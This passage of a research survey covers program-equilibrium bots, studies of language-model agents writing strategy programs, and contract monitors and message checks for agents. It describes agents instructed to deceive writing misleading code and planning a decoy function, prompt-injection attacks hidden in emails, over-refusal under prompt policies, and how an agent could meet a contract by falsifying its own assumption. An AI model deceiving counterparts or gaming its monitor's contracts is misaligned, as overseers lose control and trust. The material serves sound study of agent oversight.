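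Critch and colleagues' CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, you cooperate", needs only the second step. PrudentBot is more difficult, because ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld lets PrudentBot accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so the two programs cooperate only if θ ≤ 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 cooperates, but one with θ = 0.95 defects and exploits ε-grounded FairBot a tenth of the time.

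Under this condition, any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, provided ε is small enough for the payoffs. Oesterheld's proofs ignore the length of proofs, however, and Duclaux and colleagues' results show where that matters:

| Pairing | No limit on proofs | One shared limit k in S |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot (FairBot) with its copy | Cooperate | Cooperate for large k |
| DupocBot with CIMCIC | Cooperate | Cooperate for large k |
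| PrudentBot with DupocBot, CIMCIC or its copy | Cooperate | Depends on the open question |

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against all four, and they defect against it, except that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε.

### Objections

All these results assume that each program can read the code that the other will actually run. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange "notably artificial" and do not claim that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Critch and colleagues reply that some institutions come closer to this condition than people do, since one company can read another's bylaws and one software system can read another's source code. This answers only part of the objection, because published bylaws don't guarantee that a company follows them. If a company can deviate unnoticed, transparency no longer supports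 cooperation.

The amount of computation the search requires is a more serious obstacle. Critch and colleagues' programs try every string in alphabetical order, and with an alphabet of 100 characters there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50. The theorems also guarantee cooperation only when k is above an unspecified threshold. The polynomial bound in the Lean proof suggests that this threshold could be enormous, since (log₂ k)¹⁶ exceeds k until k is above 10³².

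Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less compute than proof search. Critch and colleagues answer that real provers use heuristics instead of trying every string, and that a verifier can be faster than simulation if it first tries hypotheses that could resolve the circular dependence between the two programs. Simulation also becomes difficult with more than two agents. If three agents each simulate the two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the expected number of simulations grows without limit when ε is below 1/2.

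Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can use different proof systems, and even contradictory ones, if both systems include a common core that is strong enough for Löb's argument. Tennenholtz's agents, by contrast, must agree on a text. A badly chosen system can still leave a FairBot open to exploitation. For example, a FairBot might use PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, against an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. The axiom implies that the opponent will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates, and the opponent defects.

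Proofs also don't help agents choose among several good agreements. Mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to look for in the prisoner's dilemma, but in other games each agent may prefer a different agreement. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot turn such games into coordination or bargaining problems and offer no way to resolve them.

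## Language-model agents that write conditional programs or work under contracts

FairBot's search for a proof would take far too long in practice. A language model can read a program in seconds and estimate what it will do, though the estimate isn't guaranteed to be right. It can also write a new program in response. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested both abilities in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, published at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

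### Predicting what a program will do

For the reading test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from Axelrod, a Python library. They gave a language model the source code of one strategy and asked it to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran each strategy to get the correct answer.

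A model might recognize a famous strategy by its name, so they also tested versions without comments or class names, and versions in which random strings replaced nearly all names. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

| Model | Prompt | Original code | Class names removed | Nearly all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Direct answer | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
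| GPT-4.1 | Step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small | Step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small | Direct answer | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they were not just recognizing strategies by name. Strategies that involve chance were harder to predict. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

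Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all cooperate for ten rounds with a cooperator, so the correct answer is "yes" for all three. A model could get a perfect score on this test without being able to tell which of them would punish a defection. An agent deciding whether to cooperate needs to know that, and the researchers could have tested it by adding an opponent that defects once.

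### Writing programs for repeated play

In the writing test, two agents based on the language model Kimi K2 played ten matches against each other. Before each match, each agent wrote a plan in English and then turned it into a Python function. The two functions played ten rounds, and then each agent could read the other's code and write a new function. Each function also received the opponent's current source code as input, so it could condition on that code directly. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing.

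The agents received one of three instructions: to maximize their score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so with deception where it helped. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid with one red and one blue coin. A player earns a point for picking up either coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

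In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler from match to match and ended up as variants of tit-for-tat. They used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, relying mostly on conditions on past moves instead. The agents still responded to each other when they wrote their programs. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9% of programs after the first match were unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

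The cooperative agents focused on defending themselves and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. These tactics did not help them much, and both they and the score maximizers made only moderate gains from exploiting cooperative agents.

### A program from the Coin Game

One deceptive agent wrote a program to play blue, as player B, against a score maximizer that played red, as player A. In condensed pseudocode, with the coins named by colour, it reads:

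```
 1  predict_target(player, other, coin1, coin2):
 2      if coin1 is at most 1 step from player: return coin1
 3      if coin2 is at least 2 steps nearer than coin1: return coin2
 4      return coin1

 5  points(b, a):
 6      B gets 1 if b is on the blue coin, 2 if b is on the red coin
 7      A gets 2 if a is on the blue coin, 1 if a is on the red coin
 8      return B's points minus A's points

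 9  for each move B can make:
10      b = B's position after the move
11      target = predict_target(A's position, b, blue, red)
12      a = A's position after one step towards target
13      keep the move if points(b, a) beats every earlier move
14  play the move kept
```

Lines 1–4 predict which coin A will go for, using a rule the agent based on A's code from the previous match. Lines 5–8 compare the points the two players would gain. When B takes the red coin, B gains one point and A loses two, so the gap changes by three, but the program counts only two. Lines 9–14 try each of B's moves, predict A's next step, and choose the move with the best result for B.

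Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe this as a search that looks one move ahead and simulates the opponent's reply, but the simulation does not affect B's choice. The function predict_target receives B's new position as "other" but never uses it, so line 12 produces the same position for A whichever move B is considering, and A's points are the same in every comparison. With or without the simulation, the program takes the red coin if it is one step away, otherwise the blue coin if that is one step away, and otherwise the first move on its list.

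The simulation also swaps the two coins. Line 11 passes the blue coin as coin1, so the program predicts that A will usually go for blue, although the agent's English plan correctly noted that A usually goes for red. The agent also planned to hide the look-ahead with a decoy function, but the finished program has no decoy, so anyone can read the loop.

The program never reads A's current code either. The agent applied the condition on A's program when writing its own, so if A has changed its program since the last match, the copied rule is out of date.

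A simple check would have shown that the simulation was useless. The program's 3 × 3 grid allows at most 9⁴ = 6,561 arrangements of two players and two coins, so a script could compare the program's output with and without the simulation for every arrangement.

### Which programs survive

To see which instruction would succeed over time, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations containing all three types of agent. If a type makes up a share x of the population, its share grows at the rate

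x × (the type's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

In the Coin Game, the score maximizers took over the population whatever the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

The paper calls these outcomes approximate program equilibria, which is generous because the simulation compares only three instructions. In a program equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching to any other program. For example, two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 points each over ten rounds, but a program that copies tit-for-tat and then defects in the last round earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 against tit-for-tat. The agents could have written such a program because they knew how many rounds they would play.

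In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with programs similar to themselves. The two agents in each pair wrote their programs independently, with no agreed text, so Tennenholtz's exact comparison would have led to defection. Over ten pairs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

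These programs played only against each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether they can resist exploitation. They may be exploitable, because the prompt suggested treating very short programs as simple strategies that might deserve cooperation, and a program that always defects needs only two lines.

### Improving a program against a known opponent

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, let a language model revise its program several times before the other agent responds. Their algorithm, Programmatic Iterated Best Response, works as follows:

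1. Both agents start with a simple program.
2. The language model o4-mini reads agent 2's source code and writes a program for agent 1.
3. The algorithm runs the two programs against each other several times. It collects any error messages along with the moves and rewards.
4. TextGrad, a tool that revises prompts in response to written feedback, uses this record to improve the prompt, and the model tries again.
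5. After a fixed number of attempts, agent 1's program stays as it is and agent 2 gets its turn.
6. At the end, the algorithm returns the pair of programs with the highest total reward.

The language model is not trained, since only the prompt changes. As in the Coin Game program, the model conditions on the opponent's code when it writes its program, and the finished program doesn't receive that code as an input.

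Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm on three one-round games in which both agents always get the same payoff. In one of them, the best pair of actions gives each agent 11, but if one agent plays its part of that pair and the other plays its second action, both lose 30. The agents reached the best outcome in all three games, but in two of them they did so immediately, which is little evidence that the repeated revisions helped.

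The fourth task was harder. Two agents had to move around a grid and act at the same moment to pick up food. Some episodes came close to the best known result, but the average varied widely and fell in the later steps, and some programs did not run. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these results are not yet stable.

The agents share a goal in all four tasks. Lin and colleagues argue that this justifies letting them read each other's code, since neither would gain by deceiving the other. It also means the experiments cannot test whether reading code helps agents cooperate when they could gain by defecting, the question that motivates research on program equilibrium. Lin and colleagues released the work as a technical report and chose not to submit this version to a conference, because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had already published the idea the two papers share.

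Neither study proves anything about the programs that the language models wrote. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner say that they did no formal verification. Lin and colleagues test whether a program runs and how much it earns, and the only equilibrium they derive is for FairBot. Verification would have been easy for some of these programs. A program without randomness that responds only to past moves can face 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of opponent moves in ten rounds, so running it on all of them would show how it plays in any ten-round game. If a program also responds to the opponent's source code, no finite set of tests covers every case.

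### Contracts for agents that call tools

Many language-model agents never write down a strategy. They choose one tool call at a time, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, so there is no program to inspect in advance. A monitor can still check each call before it takes effect. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), an unreviewed preprint from September 2026, presents a monitor called ContrAgent. ContrAgent grew out of software by Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

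A contract consists of an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee by the agent, both written in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs. The formulas are built from tests that a computer can run on a tool call, such as whether the agent is calling the refund tool or whether the amount is at most $42. The assumption may refer only to what the environment controls, including tool results, user messages, permissions and the actions of other agents. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee might be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

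Temporal operators let a guarantee refer to earlier calls:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| No refund before a policy check | (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund |
| No changes to a file after the money-laundering check | G(check → G ¬modify) |
| At most two transfers | G(number of transfers ≤ 2) |

Each call in a violation may be harmless on its own, so a filter that looks at single calls would miss all three.

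Suppose the guarantee forbids refunds before an approval and refunds above $42. The monitor would handle a session like this:

| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Refund $30 | Block, because there is no approval yet |
| Request approval, which the service grants | Allow |
| Refund $50 | Block, because the amount is above the limit |
| Refund $40 | Allow |

The monitor removes a blocked call from its record. It reports to the agent which rule the call would have broken and, where possible, what to do instead. The agent can then try again. The monitor stores a formula for what the rest of the session must satisfy and updates it after every event, so checking does not slow down as the session gets longer.

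The monitor blocks a call only when it finds that no continuation could satisfy the contract. The guardrail automata of Aminof and colleagues can report a violation earlier, when an agent lets the result depend on someone else. Under a rule such as "send a confirmation at some point after each refund", the monitor never blocks a call, because the agent could always send the confirmation later. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the confirmation is still missing.

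A session satisfies the contract if "assumption → guarantee" holds. Bloem and colleagues criticized this implication because an agent can satisfy it by making its own assumption false. Limiting the assumption to facts about the environment only partly solves the problem, since an agent can influence what its tools return. ContrAgent reduces the risk by reporting failed assumptions separately and intervening when an assumption fails permanently.

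### What the monitor prevented

Xiao and colleagues tested the monitor live on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a written policy permits some requests and forbids others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and worked on 40 tasks in each of seven domains, including banking and healthcare.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
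| No policy | 91% | 32% | None |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

ContrAgent prevented nearly all the violations and lowered task success by one percentage point. The drop was largest in healthcare, where success fell from 90% to 83% because the agent sometimes gave up after a blocked call. The other two methods often refused permitted requests, especially under long policies. With ten or more rules in the prompt, the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With a weaker model, rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

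The same contracts did less well on recorded sessions from 23 language models. They caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe sessions, and only 55% of the 95 that came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test. The 98% in the live test is a poor guide to how many violations the contracts would catch elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts don't cover, not to errors in reading the tool calls. The false alarm rate was below 1% for 19 of the 23 models.

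A second benchmark, AgentDojo, contains attacks that hide instructions in an email or other text the agent reads. The contract blocks a call that would affect an outside target, such as a payment to a new recipient, if the target first appeared in a tool's output, the user never mentioned it, and it is not on a list of legitimate targets. On recorded sessions of GPT-4o, the contract reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. A trained classifier stopped slightly more attacks but reduced the share of tasks completed to 41.9%.

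These figures are somewhat too favorable. The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have. A recording also cannot show what the agent would have done after a blocked call. Most of the attacks that got through involved no harmful tool call, for instance because the attacker only wanted to change the agent's written answer.

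The contracts can also be used to grade finished sessions. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the right result in all four attempts on 25–60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule. Nearly all of its successful sessions broke the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. If that rule is excluded from the grading, the model completed 19–59% of tasks four times without a violation.

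### Translating English rules into formulas

Most policies are written in English, and a contract depends on how accurately its formulas express them. In ContrAgent, a language model turns a sentence from the policy into a formula with blanks for the basic facts. A fixed procedure fills the blanks with tests from ContrAgent's list, and the system translates the finished formula back into English for a person to review.

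Xiao and colleagues used only contracts that people had inspected, and they do not report how often the model's first draft was right. Their benchmark results therefore measure the monitor and the reviewed contracts together, not the accuracy of the translation. They leave fully automatic translation to future work.

Even short sentences can go wrong. "Issue refunds only after approval" might become

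¬refund U approval.

This formula also requires an approval to occur at some point, so an agent would violate it in a session where nobody wanted a refund. The correct version adds "∨ G ¬refund", as in the first rule of the earlier table. Both formulas could be translated back into English as "no refund before approval", so a reviewer who reads only the English might not notice the mistake.

Similarly, "if the customer asks for a refund, check the policy" could mean G(ask → X check) or G(ask → F check). The first makes the monitor block every other action until the agent has checked the policy, whereas the second never makes it block an action.

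Conditions on what another agent would do, such as "cooperate if the other agent would punish a defection", are even harder to translate because LTLf cannot express them. A translation into Strategy Logic would have to choose between ∀x ∃y and ∃y ∀x, which depends on whether the agent will know the other's strategy before it acts, and the English sentence usually leaves this unclear. So high accuracy on temporal rules would not show that a model can translate strategic ones.

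### Checking messages in a negotiation

When two agents belong to different owners, a monitor may see only the messages between them. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardizes how agents find each other and exchange tasks, but it does not regulate how they negotiate. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, an unreviewed preprint from August 2026, Albayaydh and Zhao add a program between the agents that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation. One rule requires turn numbers to rise by one, another fixes the deadline, and a third lets only the auctioneer see sealed bids. If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to the sender. It forwards legal but suspicious messages with a note, for example when an agent makes an offer that is worse for itself than its last one.

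In the main experiment, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. Agent 1 values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, while agent 2's values are the reverse. If each agent takes the good it prefers, their total is 400. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but yields only 300, or 75% of the maximum. Each row of the table covers 30 negotiations:

| Model | Negotiation | Reached agreement | Average efficiency of agreements | Standard deviation |
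|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The 90% in the first row is too low. When Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations counted as failures, they found that two had ended in agreements that their software had missed.

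The checks made the results more uniform but did not clearly improve them. Average efficiency rose by 2.4 points for one model and fell by 0.7 for the other. With 30 negotiations per row, such differences could easily be due to chance. The smaller model did little better than an equal split under any condition.

The second experiment was an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value then does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the others bid. The agent with the highest value, 90, won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 auctions, whereas Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100.

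Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's theoretical guarantee does not automatically carry over to language models. This is slightly too strong, because the theory shows that honesty is a best reply, but other bids can be best replies too. If the other agents bid their true values of 65 and 40, any bid between 75 and 100 wins at a price of 65, so the inexact bids cost the winner nothing.

In a third experiment, three agents had to divide up five tasks and reached agreement in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao report the experiment as a failure, partly because a programming error gave the agents the same instructions under every condition.

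Albayaydh and Zhao note that their program checks individual messages and does not prove anything about all the states a negotiation could reach. Two agents could exchange valid offers until the deadline without either accepting. The rules can also contain mistakes. Under one rule, the shares the two agents request in their latest offers may not add up to more than the whole. Read literally, this forbids an agent that has been offered 40% of a good from asking for 50%, which rules out most bargaining. Model checking the protocol before use could reveal both problems, but not whether an agent has been honest about its values, since those never appear in the messages.

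### Why reliabilities do not multiply

Suppose each agent in a system keeps its contract on 90% of tasks. The usual estimate of how often two such agents both keep their contracts is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which assumes that their failures are independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this assumption in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, another unreviewed preprint from August 2026, and found it badly wrong for agents that run on the same language model.

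In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another in 18,000 trials. When both used the same version of Mistral Small, they both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one of them failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures. Choosing that model from another company made no significant further difference.

The table applies a similar overlap to 1,000 tasks, with each agent failing on 100 of them:

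| Result | Independent failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 810 | 895 |
| Exactly one fails | 180 | 10 |
| Both fail | 10 | 95 |

The overlap is a problem if the second agent is a backup, but not if the task needs both agents. When both must succeed, multiplying their success rates gives 81%, which underestimates the true rate of 89.5%. When one success is enough, multiplying their failure rates gives 1%, but the true rate is 9.5%. The backup is almost useless because it fails on nearly the same tasks as the first agent.

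Voting also helps less when agents fail on the same tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a group of three agents that each succeed on 61% of tasks, where the group succeeds if at least two agents do. If the agents failed independently, the group would fail on 34% of tasks. With the measured overlap in failures, it would fail on roughly 37%, compared with 39% for a single agent.

One alternative is to assume nothing about how failures overlap. In the worst case for a task that needs every agent, no two agents fail on the same task, so their failure rates add up. Two agents with 90% reliability then succeed together on at least 80% of tasks. For four agents with 75% reliability, the lower bound is zero, which is valid but uninformative.

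Bhardwaj and colleagues improve this bound by measuring how often the agents succeed together. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60% of tasks, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. Among the 60% of tasks on which agent 1 succeeds, agent 2 also succeeds on 46.5 points and agent 3 on 46.5 points. These two sets have to fit within 60 points, so they overlap by at least

46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 points.

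All three agents therefore succeed together on at least 33% of tasks. Without the measurements for pairs, the lower bound would be zero.

For larger systems, the method uses linear programming to find the lowest reliability among all patterns of joint successes that are compatible with the measurements. Because the measurements come from a limited sample, the method uses a confidence interval for each one instead of a single value. In an experiment with four agents, measuring single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.6% on reliability. Adding measurements for groups of three raised the bound to 41.2%.

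Reliability calculated from a fitted statistical model of the dependence can be wrong. In the three-agent example, a common model gives 39%, but the true figure could be 33%, because the measurements for single agents and pairs are compatible with both. If it is 33%, more data of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 39% without moving it towards the true figure.

The new bound still assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a fixed mix. It applies only to that mix, the measured versions of the language models, and the same arrangement of agents, so upgrading any model requires new measurements. If an operator can run the complete system on enough test tasks, counting how often it succeeds is simpler and makes no assumption about how the agents' failures are related.
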